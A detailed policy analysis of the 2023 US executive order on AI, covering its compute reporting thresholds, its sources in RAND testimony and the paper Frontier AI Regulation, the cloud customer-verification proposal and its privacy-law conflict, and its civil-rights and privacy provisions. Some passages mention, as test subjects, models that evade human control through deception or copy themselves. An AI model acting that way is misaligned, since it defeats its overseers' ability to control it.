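Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed it. The order covered nearly all of Alstott's subjects, but mostly with weaker measures than he had proposed. Some of the order's most distinctive wording had appeared about two months before he testified, in documents that RAND did not publish.

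### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty in section 4.2 covered any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one, so it began before training did. Under the Federal Register text, the company had to keep the government informed about:

- the training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that process from sophisticated attackers
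- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, and the steps it had taken to make the model safer

Commerce also had to require anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, including a university or a private individual, to report it. Those reporting had to disclose the cluster's location and computing power, but not its purpose.

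The order let the Commerce Department set the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting three other departments and the director of national intelligence. Until it did so, the reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models. They also covered any computing cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

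The interim limits covered "any model" that exceeded them. This seems to include a small biological model that doesn't fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. That definition requires broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters.

### The arithmetic of the thresholds

A cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in about a month, which gave officials a good reason to want to know where such clusters were. At its full theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, the cluster would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, it would take 29 days.

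The same cluster would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. But a laboratory could reach it in the same 29 days with a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The laboratory would then have to report its model but not its cluster, which would have only a thousandth of the computing capacity that triggers reporting.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published three months before the order, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) praised a computing threshold as simple and objective but described its weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the dangerous models. A developer could also publish a model just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it further.

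The order required Commerce to update the limits regularly, which could account for improvements in algorithms. It did not specify how to count the computation when two developers train the same model in turn.

### Alstott's six proposals beside the order

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that the government needed to oversee the hardware, training and release of powerful models. He told senators that models could already help people outside any government plan a biological attack. The table sets his proposals beside the order's text.

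| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
| --- | --- |
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and identify anyone running a very large computation | Required reports on clusters, and told Commerce to propose reports and identity checks for foreign cloud customers |
| Make developers secure models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Required developers to report what security they had |
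| Make these models undergo an independent assessment, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing in section 4 |
| Make sellers of synthetic genes, and of machines that produce them, identify their customers | Included customer screening in a framework for sellers to follow voluntarily |
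| Make sellers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening and tied it to federal research funding, without setting a length |

The proposal for independent assessment was weakened the most. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He wanted a risk assessment before training, regular tests during training, and a safety review before release. If a model failed, the developer might have to keep working on it instead of releasing it.

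Under the order's interim rule, a developer had to hand over the results of "any" tests it had run on the listed subjects, so a developer that had run none would have had little to report. NIST's guidance could later make the testing more uniform, but it would not require independent testers.

The order kept parts of Alstott's idea as preparation for possible future rules. Section 4.1 required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or with attacks on infrastructure. Section 4.4 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend ways of overseeing models that might help people make such weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. But section 4.2 did not give the government the right to test a company's model itself.

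Alstott's security proposal changed in a similar way. He suggested that at 10^26 operations, a developer and whoever ran its hardware would have to maintain responsible security. The order used the same number to determine who had to describe their security. A company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately, though it might well improve its security before reporting to the government.

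A safe harbour is a legal protection for people who disclose something under agreed conditions. Alstott wanted one so that companies and agencies could tell each other about safety problems and work on solutions. Without it, a company might keep quiet about a flaw for fear of a lawsuit or a regulator. Section 4 creates an advisory board of outside experts on AI and critical infrastructure, which could recommend better ways to respond to incidents. However, the section does not protect companies that report incidents.

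The order's nearest equivalent to a safe harbour is in its health section, which planned a programme to track medical errors involving AI, working with Patient Safety Organizations, to which hospitals can report errors in confidence under a 2005 law. That could help a hospital whose diagnostic software had failed, but not a developer that had found a dangerous ability in its newest model. A broad safe harbour would probably have needed a statute too, since a president cannot cancel liability that Congress or the states have created.

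The proposals on gene synthesis concern companies that make DNA from sequences customers send them and ship it to those customers. Screening means comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who is buying. Alstott wanted to make screening compulsory for everyone, including the makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

The order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" screening. Agencies that fund life-science research then had 180 days to require the researchers they funded to buy only from sellers that followed it. This gave sellers a strong commercial reason to screen, because many of their customers depend on federal grants. But privately funded buyers could still buy from sellers that did not screen.

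Cruz was therefore wrong about the safe harbour, at least as far as section 4 is concerned. He was right about the subjects of the other five proposals, but his claim is still misleading about them. Only the reporting of clusters became a duty of the kind Alstott had described, and the order set a higher threshold for it.

### Ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand

Alstott gave a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced AI chips as an example of a large one. The order set its threshold in computing power, so the number of chips needed to reach it depends on the model of chip. With the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training, 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^19 operations a second, a tenth of the threshold. An owner would need about 100,000 H100s to reach it, or about 320,000 of the older A100s.

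The order did not specify how precise the numbers in these operations had to be. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the limit to about 50,000 chips. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high as that for calculations in which the chip can skip half the work. Using that figure would lower the limit to about 25,000 chips, which is still higher than Alstott's limit.

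The difference matters because 10,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could train a model above the general threshold in about nine and a half months. The developer would have to report the model, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster. If one company did both, the government would still learn about the training. The gap is more serious if a developer rents the cluster and fails to report, because officials would have no report from the owner to alert them. An owner could also avoid having to report a cluster by spreading its chips over several data centres, since the order only counted machines together if they were in the same centre.

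### Earlier versions of the same wording

The 10^26 figure is weak evidence of Alstott's influence, because an official who had never spoken to him could have taken it from *Frontier AI Regulation*, as could Alstott himself. In an appendix to that paper, Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 operations as their example of a threshold above which a model might have dangerous abilities, and suggested exempting models below it at first. The number later became common, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

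The paper resembles the order more closely in its description of dangerous models. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert "design and synthesize" new biological or chemical weapons, one with extraordinary hacking abilities, and one that evades human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition lists the same three abilities in the same sequence, and changes only "and" to "or" in the last phrase. Because the phrase is unusual, its appearance in both documents is much stronger evidence of a connection than a shared round number. Alstott's short testimony does not contain the phrase.

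The order added nuclear and radiological weapons to the paper's examples and left out one, highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, such as those that design toxic compounds, because they thought more specific rules would suit such models better. The order's lower threshold for biological data put some narrow models under the same reporting rule as the large general ones.

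The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make developers meet the standards. Under the order, NIST would write guidelines and Commerce would collect reports, but nobody would make developers follow the guidelines. The paper had suggested giving a regulator enforcement powers, or requiring licenses to release models and perhaps to develop them.

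The interim list of tests seems to have a different source, the commitments that the White House published in July. The tests for companies in that document covered, in order, biological, chemical and radiological risks; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-copying; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The order lists the first four subjects in the same sequence, but it narrows the first to biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups and omits societal risks. The matching sequence makes it very likely that the drafters consulted the commitments.

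The companies had promised to publish reports on their new models, including the results of their safety tests. The order also required them to give those results to the government. Officials could get details that would be dangerous to publish, but customers, journalists and outside researchers would still depend on the companies' voluntary promise.

The interest in hardware goes back further. In March 2023 Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, asked senators to consider requirements for tracking where powerful AI hardware went and what people used it for. By September the idea was familiar enough that Senator Mitt Romney raised it before any witness did at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing where Alstott spoke (*Advanced Technology*, 2023). Romney said people in earlier briefings had suggested keeping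 track of powerful chips and having experts test each new generation of AI before its release. Romney, a Republican like Cruz, said he was "more terrified" of AI than hopeful about it.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The order's definition begins with a model "trained on broad data" that "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns from data that people have not labelled. Almost the same words appear in *Frontier AI Regulation*, where Anderljung and colleagues quote them from an earlier report by Stanford researchers. An official could have taken the wording from the paper, the report, or any of the many documents that had since repeated the definition.

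Alstott's proposals could also partly reflect ideas that White House officials were already discussing. A few days before the signing, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with the order, so Alstott's colleagues may already have been working on it when he testified. Officials had also helped write the July commitments, so the match between those commitments and the order's list of tests may only mean that officials reused their own work.

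People also moved between these groups. Tantum Collins, a co-author of the paper, had worked on AI and national security at the White House science office, according to his GovAI profile. The paper's acknowledgements thank Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, for feedback. A phrase from the paper could have reached the order through a former official, a company or the donor's network. Dated drafts of the order would be much better evidence than a comparison of the published texts.

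### How far the industry proposed these rules

Some of the rules can fairly be called industry proposals. Anthropic and Microsoft had already wanted developers to tell the government about large training runs, and OpenAI had suggested basing extra duties on computing power. *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it noted that their employers did not necessarily endorse it. The list of tests came from commitments that the companies had helped write.

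"The industry" here means a few leading developers. Trade groups representing many more companies had asked for voluntary rules. The gene-synthesis measures came from concern about biological weapons, and nobody has traced them to AI companies. The cloud rules began under an earlier president. The leading developers had also said they would accept stricter rules than these, so it would be misleading to describe the mild final rules as simply what they had asked for.

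Anderljung and colleagues warned of regulatory capture and recommended seeking detailed advice from academics and civil society before putting any of their proposals into effect. The White House consulted civil-rights groups, but the published record contains much less from them on computing thresholds than on hiring or policing. They had a formal chance to object to the cloud rules.

### The proposal on cloud customers

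The cloud rules built on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. That order dealt with hackers who rented American servers, attacked someone, and moved to new servers before investigators could identify them. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's order extended the plan to foreign resellers and added reports on AI training. His letter to the Speaker of the House presented these measures as further steps to address the same national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

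Commerce put both orders into one proposal in January 2024. As the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes it, a company would do the following:

1. Collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
2. Work out which customers were foreign and verify their identities, including those of any foreigner who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least a quarter of it.
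3. Keep the verification records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.
4. Report to Commerce when it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer's transaction could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

The company would have to make its foreign resellers run similar checks and drop any that did not. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many firms resold cloud services.

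### A conflict with an older privacy law

The most serious objection concerned the reports on AI training. Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the 1986 Stored Communications Act restricts what providers of computer storage and processing can tell the government about their customers. The government normally needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, unless the customer consents or someone's life is in immediate danger. Commerce wanted companies to hand over customers' names, addresses and payment details within 15 days, without meeting any of these conditions.

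Commerce relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a general law from the 1970s. Courts usually apply a later, more specific statute over an earlier, general one, and neither an executive order nor a regulation can override a statute. Salgado and Litt acknowledged that Commerce might have an answer, but it did not mention the problem in its proposal. Salgado had run Google's law-enforcement and security work, and Litt had been the chief lawyer for the director of national intelligence, so the objection was not limited to people who distrust surveillance.

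The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) agreed with them and asked Commerce to drop the reports or limit them to companies outside the 1986 law. It noted that the government could still get the information with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with a national security letter in a terrorism or espionage case. Relying on those demands would protect customers better, but it would not replace the reports. An investigator needs some reason to ask about a particular customer, while the reports were meant to tell officials about training runs they did not know about. If the government wanted reports without individual demands, asking Congress to change the law was the safest option.

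The order itself had required Commerce to propose the reports, so the department could not have removed the conflict entirely through better drafting. The White House had presented the order as protecting privacy, yet one of its safety provisions apparently required companies to do something a privacy law prohibits.

### Records on everyone to find the foreigners

The Center for Democracy & Technology objected to how much information companies would hold, though it did not think the record-keeping was illegal. A company could find its foreign customers only by asking everyone. A driving licence does not prove that someone is a citizen or permanent resident, because foreign visitors can get one. Companies might therefore ask Americans for passports or green cards and keep copies in case of an audit. The center wanted companies to destroy such documents promptly after checking them. The Consumer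 Choice Center (2024), a consumer group that favours free markets, likewise warned that companies would have to log all their users.

Commerce had tried to limit the burden. The proposal did not require companies to verify Americans' identities, and it let them choose whether to verify foreigners' identities with documents or by other methods. Commerce had decided not to ask for national identification numbers, proposed restricting access to staff who needed it, and asked for advice on deleting Americans' data. It also believed that many companies already collected most of the information. That is a reasonable answer about names and payment details, but it doesn't address the center's worry about passports, because a company afraid of penalties might ask for more proof than the rule required.

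Foreign customers faced a greater risk, because companies would keep their records for two years even if nobody suspected them of anything. The Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human-rights organisations, argued in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that these collections would attract hackers and government demands, and could harm civil-society groups around the world. Commerce said the two years would give investigators time to obtain records after an attack. Some commenters on the 2021 order doubted that the records would be very useful, because skilled hackers would get round the identity checks.

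Many businesses also opposed the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly and ineffective, and wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer and communications companies, questioned Commerce's legal authority and raised concerns about privacy. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked that companies be allowed to rely on what customers certified about their own AI models. These groups had an interest in avoiding the cost, but they agreed with the civil-liberties groups on privacy.

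The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, saw promise in Commerce's alternative to the identity checks, which exempted companies that had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. This approach suits the 2021 order, because a hacker's behaviour may reveal more than a false name. It works less well for AI training, because training a model may not look like abuse.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, recommended separating the two orders for much the same reason. It accepted that customer checks could help with AI if they focused on the most capable models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had proposed something similar in the month Biden signed the order. Cloud companies would check only customers who used enough computing to train a model at about the level of GPT-4 or above, and could measure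 that use without looking at the customers' data. Very few people could afford that much computing, so the checks would not apply to a dissident renting a server for a website. A rule like this would have served the order's purpose with far fewer records, though it would have done little about ordinary hackers. Reports to the government would still have had to comply with the 1986 law.

### Developers' plans and the fear for speech

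In his letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz objected to the government learning about companies' work at such an early stage. Companies above the computing threshold had to disclose their plans, which competitors and foreign spies would want to see. Section 4.2 did not say which officials could read the reports or how long the government could keep them. Under the Defense Production Act, a company can ask the government not to publish what it submits, but the president can set that protection aside for national defence.

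Cruz also feared that NIST's "woke" standards would let officials influence what models could say. If NIST had added tests for discriminatory outputs, a developer would have had to report the results but would not have had to change its model. Some developers might still have changed their models to get better results, especially if they hoped to sell to the government.

The cloud proposal gave critics a better example than anything Cruz cited. The order's definition of a dangerous model had left out disinformation, but Commerce put it back for the cloud reports. Its draft definition covered large models that could help with cyberattacks, and its examples included generating or spreading "disinformation or misinformation". The Center for Democracy & Technology thought this could cover almost any model that produces text or images, so the government might receive the details of any foreigner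 training a large one.

The proposal's broad definition was a real danger, though not an immediate one. A model would count only if it met technical conditions that Commerce had yet to publish, which Commerce said might include a computing threshold. Until Commerce set them, the order's threshold for cloud reports was more than 10^26 operations on a cluster large enough to be reportable. But Commerce planned to set the conditions through interpretive rules, which agencies can usually issue without first asking for public comment. Critics therefore had good reason to object to the definition while it was still a proposal.

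The identity rules also raised free speech concerns for people who had nothing to do with AI. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* argued that the rules threatened online speech. Commerce defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services, which people often use to hide their location, and the networks that deliver web pages. Even Americans who published anonymously through a rented server would have to give the company a name and a means of payment. Biden himself had warned in Section 2 of his order that improperly collecting people's data could chill First Amendment rights.

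## How the discrimination and privacy provisions compare with what was asked

The order's testing rules resemble papers and promises by AI developers and security researchers, while its provisions on discrimination and privacy are closer to the letters that civil-rights groups sent the White House during drafting. The ACLU's letter to Vice President Harris, dated 3 August 2023, is useful for comparison because it describes both the harms and the government powers that could address them. The ACLU wanted the White House to make the principles of the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework binding through civil-rights enforcement, guidance to companies, conditions on federal spending, and research into how organisations use AI.

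Four other letters add detail. In June more than 60 groups, including the ACLU, signed a letter that the Leadership Conference published as *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*. On the same day as the ACLU, the think tank Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other organisations asked for an order with no exemption for the police or national security. Upturn's *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), which EPIC and three other groups signed, focused on getting companies to test their systems for bias. In September the Center for American Progress (2023) and a much larger coalition sent a shorter letter with five demands.

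| Request | Who made it | What the order did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the Blueprint binding on the government | ACLU, Center for American Progress | Told OMB to require certain practices, some of them from the Blueprint (10.1(b)) |
| Have agencies plan how to enforce civil-rights law against discriminatory AI | ACLU | Called a meeting of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days (7.1(a)) |
| Tell employers how the law applies to AI in hiring | ACLU | Required guidance for federal contractors within a year (7.3(a)) |
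| Finish the guidance on tenant screening | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Required it within 180 days (7.3(c)) |
| Get companies to look for less discriminatory models | ACLU, Upturn | Encouraged two regulators to consider requiring bias checks on lending models (7.3(b)) |
| Attach conditions to federal money for state and local AI | ACLU, Center for American Progress | Required a plan and guidance on benefits (7.2(b)), but set no conditions on police grants |
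| Apply the same rules to the police | ACLU, Center for American Progress | Covered federal police through OMB (10.1(b)) and asked for a report on criminal justice (7.1(b)) |
| Apply the same rules to intelligence agencies | ACLU, Center for American Progress | Left national security systems to a later memorandum (4.8, 10.1(i)) |
| Limit the personal data that agencies collect | Center for American Progress | Told OMB to identify the data that agencies buy, except for national security (9(a)) |

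The ACLU and several other signatories wanted a ban on face recognition, but none of these five letters asked for one, so extreme demands cannot explain the order's gaps on policing.

### How much of the Blueprint became binding

Section 2(d) of the order says the administration will "build on" the Blueprint, which does not oblige an agency to do anything in particular. Section 10.1(b) has more force. It gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance that had to include "required minimum risk-management practices" for government AI affecting people's rights or safety. The Federal Register text lists six practices derived from the Blueprint and NIST's framework:

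- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discrimination, including unintended harm to particular groups
- telling people that the agency is using AI
- monitoring the system once it is in use
- giving people human consideration and a remedy after an adverse decision

OMB could leave some of these out, because the order asks for them only "where appropriate". The ACLU's list also included independent audits, privacy protections and, if necessary, the withdrawal of a faulty system. The Center for American Progress put the last point more strongly in its August letter, saying that the government should not use an AI system unless it had been shown to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory. The order would require agencies to look for discrimination and reduce it. It does not require them to stop using a system they cannot fix, though OMB was free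 to add that rule.

The groups had raised their demands over the summer. In June they wanted to make the Blueprint binding "through OMB guidance". By September they said that including it in OMB's guidance would not be enough, and that the president should impose it directly on every agency, contractor and grantee. Biden's order came closer to the June request. This matters because OMB can rewrite its guidance without the president issuing a new order.

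The ACLU also pointed out that a 2020 law already required OMB to write policies on how agencies buy and use AI, including best practices for reducing discriminatory bias. The order added a new deadline, minimum requirements and an explicit link to the Blueprint.

Two smaller provisions resemble requests in the August letter from the Center for American Progress. The groups suggested a White House council on AI, and section 12 created one. They also wanted agencies to include more information in their public lists of AI systems, and section 10.1(e) required OMB to expand what agencies report about risks. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, since presidents often set up coordinating councils and Congress had already required the lists.

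The White House certainly knew what it was declining to do. Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) reported in August that industry groups disagreed about making the Blueprint binding. In a letter of 11 October, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2023), members of Congress urged Biden to base the order on the Blueprint.

### Enforcement, hiring and housing

The ACLU complained that many agencies had not prioritized enforcing civil-rights laws when a decision involved an automated tool. As an example of what they could do, it cited the Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, whose algorithms had targeted housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. It wanted every agency with civil-rights powers to write an enforcement plan and carry it out.

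Section 7.1(a) instead directed the Attorney General to support agencies' enforcement of existing law, and to have the head of the Civil Rights Division convene federal civil-rights offices by 28 January 2024. The officials would discuss how to use their powers fully, coordinate better and raise public awareness of discriminatory AI. They might well have made plans, but the order did not call for any, or for a public account of their decisions. It also does not mention the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal body for job discrimination, which had already issued guidance on AI in 2022 and 2023.

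The order did not create the new technology office that Upturn wanted inside the Civil Rights Division. The government has long sent undercover testers to landlords and lenders to check whether they discriminate by race. The office would have developed similar tests for algorithms, such as submitting applications that differ in only one respect.

The order also does not mention the search for less discriminatory models, which Upturn and the ACLU requested. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Suppose two models that predict whether rental applicants will pay their rent are both right 85 per cent of the time, but one wrongly rejects twice as many Black applicants as the other. A company that tests only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the fairer model and may never find it. Upturn wanted agencies to explore how companies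 could search for fairer models before and after putting a system into use.

The closest provision is section 7.3(b), on mortgages and other loans. It encouraged the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider requiring the companies they regulate to check lending models for bias. Such a rule would have bound lenders, but neither regulator had to write one.

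The ACLU cited research finding that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used AI or other automated tools to screen and advance job candidates. Section 7.3(a) gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance on discrimination in AI hiring, but only for federal contractors. Contractors had more reason than most employers to follow the guidance because the department already audited them for job discrimination. Other employers would have only the voluntary best practices in section 6.

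The tenant-screening provision was firmer. Under section 7.3(c), the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had to issue guidance within 180 days on how screening with eviction, criminal and credit records can break federal law. The guidance also had to cover the algorithms that determine who sees housing advertisements, the subject of the Meta settlement. The administration had promised the screening guidance in October 2022, and by June 2023 the civil-rights groups were asking it to finish without delay.

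Section 8 comes closest to the audits "throughout their lifecycle" that the ACLU asked for, but only in health. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to have its agencies develop a strategy for checking the quality of AI in healthcare, including what they would need to assess tools before sale and monitor them afterwards. It also gave the Education Department a year to write guidance on AI in schools, including human review of AI decisions. Neither provision required hospitals or schools to test AI tools, though both could lead to useful safeguards.

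### Benefits that states run

States run many benefit programmes with federal money, and some use software to help decide who qualifies. Section 7.2(b) gave two departments 180 days to address this. Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had to publish a plan. The order suggested that the plan promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Agriculture Department, which oversees food stamps, had to issue guidance to the state and local officials who run its programmes. The guidance was meant to help them work out when applicants could appeal to a human, and to let auditors examine the logic behind individual decisions.

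Federal law already entitled people to a hearing if a state denied them Medicaid or food stamps, but the order's provisions on notice and auditable logic could make those hearings more useful. An official who cannot find out why software cut someone's benefits will struggle to say whether it was wrong. The order gave no similar instruction about state systems for unemployment insurance.

Section 7.2(a) requires agencies to use their civil-rights offices and powers against unlawful discrimination by AI in the federal government's own programmes, but the directive does not apply to their "civil or criminal enforcement authorities". This exception could mean only that agencies stay free to decide which cases to bring. It could also exempt the AI they use in enforcement, such as software that picks taxpayers for audits or benefit recipients for fraud investigations. On that broader reading, section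 7.2(a) would help someone whom an algorithm wrongly refused a benefit, but not someone whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud.

The exclusion applies only to section 7.2(a). It does not release enforcement agencies from OMB's minimum practices, and it could not suspend civil-rights statutes.

### Policing, and the technology the order never names

The order does not name face recognition. It mentions biometric data only in section 7.3(d), on people with disabilities, where the examples are gaze direction, eye tracking, gait and hand motions.

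Section 7.1(b) gave the Attorney General a year to report to the president on the use of AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole, bail, risk assessment, police surveillance, predictive policing, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to identify where AI could make policing more efficient and accurate, and to recommend best practices, including limits on use. Police departments would not have to follow its recommendations. The report could also propose legislation.

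The 2023 order brings in face recognition through a cross-reference. It required the best practices to address the concerns in section 13(e)(i) of Executive Order 14074, Biden's 2022 order on policing. The 2022 order, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, names facial recognition, other biometric technologies and predictive algorithms. It directed the justice and homeland security departments and the science office to ensure that any police use of these tools was regularly assessed for accuracy in the setting where officers used them, and did not disproportionately harm people because of race, sex, disability or other characteristics. The Attorney General could hardly address those concerns without writing about face recognition.

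The earlier order gave those officials until 25 November 2023 to publish best practices and recommend guidelines. Biden signed the AI order 26 days before that deadline, so it pointed to standards that the government had not yet published.

Section 3(l) defines "Federal law enforcement agency", but the term appears nowhere else in the order. The drafters may have cut a rule about those agencies and forgotten the definition, or they may have copied the definition from the policing order without needing it. A deleted rule would fit Venkatasubramanian's account of how hard officials found the subject, but only earlier drafts could show which explanation is right.

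Section 10.1(b) makes no exception for law enforcement, so it covered federal police. OMB's later rules covered police use of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep govt agency AI inventory*. Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024) objected, however, that agencies could waive those rules too easily.

The nine groups that wrote in August had proposed requiring any automated system that local police bought with federal grants to comply with the Blueprint. The order attached a similar kind of condition, on DNA screening, to life-science grants. Conditions on police grants may have been legally harder to impose, because Congress sets the formula for the largest programme and several courts had blocked conditions that the first Trump administration attached to it. The order could still have told the Attorney General to find out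 which grants allowed a condition, but it did not.

### Where national security begins

The order sets the scope of national security differently in three sections. Section 10.1(i) exempts AI that is "a component of a national security system" from OMB's guidance. Section 4.8 makes the later memorandum broader, covering those systems and also AI used for military and intelligence purposes. Section 9 exempts purchased data used "for the purposes of national security", a phrase the order does not define.

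Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing in Just Security, treated military and intelligence purposes as part of the exemption from OMB's guidance. Section 10.1(i) is narrower, exempting only AI used in national security systems. Under federal law, routine business software, such as payroll and personnel systems, does not count as a national security system merely because a military or intelligence agency depends on it. An intelligence agency that used AI to screen job applicants could therefore still have to follow the guidance.

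That would not have satisfied the ACLU, which was worried about AI that helps decide whom the government watches, puts on a watchlist, labels a security risk or attacks with lethal weapons. Such tools are much more likely to be part of a national security system. The order gave officials 270 days to propose a memorandum covering these systems, with risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons" and, "in appropriate contexts", other people. The order did not specify those practices, so someone on a watchlist could not count on notice or human review. MLex reports that the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology later criticised the finished memorandum for relying too much on agencies to police themselves.

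### The personal data that agencies buy

Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, police have generally needed a warrant to get detailed records of a person's movements from a phone company, but an agency can often buy similar information from a data broker without one. The Privacy Act of 1974 does not regulate much of this trade. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Considerations for Federal Privacy Policy* (2024) explains that the act protects records that an agency maintains, and that brokers are not agencies.

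Section 9(a) required OMB to identify the commercially available information that agencies buy, directly or through contractors. OMB also had to evaluate how agencies collect, share and dispose of any of this information that identifies people. The evaluation might lead to new guidance, but the order set no deadline for either task.

The review of agencies' data purchases was more thorough than privacy experts had expected. In The Record's *Biden AI order could lead to reforms in how federal agencies work*, John Davisson of EPIC said there had never been a government-wide accounting like it, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that it was not limited to data for AI. But its national security exception left out the purchases that had recently caused the most alarm, those by intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had revealed in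 June 2023 that these agencies were buying large amounts of sensitive personal data.

Listing the data that agencies buy does not restrict the purchases. Cody Venzke of the ACLU thought some of the data was so personal that police should need a warrant or a judge's oversight to get it, and a bill before Congress would have required a court order. The coalitions that wrote in August and September had asked for data minimisation, a rule that agencies collect only what they need for a particular service. Because this rule would apply to the government itself, Biden could probably have ordered at least part of it without Congress. Jain defended the weaker measure, arguing that disclosure might bring public pressure or lead Congress to pass a law.

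Section 9 also gave OMB 180 days to ask the public how to make privacy impact assessments more effective. A 2002 law requires an agency to write one when it develops or buys a system that handles identifiable information. The assessment describes what the agency collects and why, how it protects and shares the information, and what choice people have.

The Congressional Research Service says officials may disagree about which changes to a system create a new risk. If an agency adds purchased location data to an old database, its software may be able to infer where people worship or which doctors they see. The agency might regard this as the same system with more data and never update the assessment.

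### A technical remedy for a legal gap

The rest of section 9 promotes privacy-enhancing technologies. Besides differential privacy, the order's list includes federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on separate computers, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it. The National Science Foundation had 120 days to fund a research network on these technologies. NIST had a year to write guidelines to help agencies judge how well differential privacy works.

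Agencies needed such guidelines because the strength of the protection varies enormously. Let M be a method of answering questions about a dataset, and let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding someone's record can make any answer at most about 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees almost nothing. Losses also add up across questions. By the simplest method of counting, an agency that answers 100 questions at ε = 0.1 each has an overall guarantee of only ε = 10, so it could truthfully say that it used differential privacy while guaranteeing people very little.

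Critics object more fundamentally that even a strong guarantee does not settle who may collect data or what they may do with it. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) described the lack of a comprehensive federal law as a limit on the whole order. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), a scholarly paper on privacy-enhancing technologies in general, argues that they can hide people's identities and still help an organisation categorise and control populations. For example, a screening company might learn from well-protected data that tenants from one neighbourhood miss more rent payments. Nobody could tell whose records it had used, but every later applicant from that neighbourhood might get a lower score.

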